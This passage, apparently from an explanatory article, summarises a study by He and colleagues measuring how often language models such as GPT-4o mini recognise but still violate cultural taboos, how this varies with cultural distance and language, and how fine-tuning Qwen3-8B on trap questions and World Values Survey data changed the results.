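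He and colleagues also matched the answers taboo by taboo. In English, GPT-4o mini recognised and broke 68.2% of the taboos, recognised and respected 27.2%, and failed to recognise the rest. These figures probably exaggerate the gap between recognising taboos and respecting them. The model counted as recognising 95% of the taboos although it got only 76% of the knowledge questions right, so the rule for recognition must have been lenient. Perhaps it required only one correct answer out of the three or four questions on each taboo, and someone tossing a coin would get at least one of three right 88% of the time.

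A stricter count still leaves a gap between what the model knew and what it did. If it knew 76% of the taboos and broke 71%, it must have both known and broken at least 47% of them. Correcting for lucky guesses on the yes-or-no questions would lower this figure, but not to zero. GPT-4o judged which replies counted as violations, and it mostly agreed with human judges. Failing to mention a taboo could count as a violation, so the figures cover both rude advice and missing warnings.

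The results also don't show a consistent Western advantage. Models knew most about taboos in English-speaking countries and parts of Europe, but when questioned in English, several of them fell into more traps about cultures close to the English-speaking world than about distant ones. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation between cultural distance and violations was −0.47. He and colleagues suggest that models are more cautious about cultures far from the language of the question. A foreign setting may prompt models to consider customs more than a familiar one does.

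Training can change this behaviour quickly. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on new trap questions with good answers, leaving out any that resembled the test. The model then fell into 22.0% of traps, down from 67.5%, but its accuracy on knowledge questions also fell, from 75.6% to 69.0%, because it had started reacting to sensitive words regardless of country. They then mixed in training questions based on the World Values Survey. With this mixed training, the share of taboos that the model both recognised and respected rose from 28.9% to 75.3% in English, but only from 31.1% to 59.1% in Spanish. They attribute the smaller gain to the model having learned from less Spanish text.
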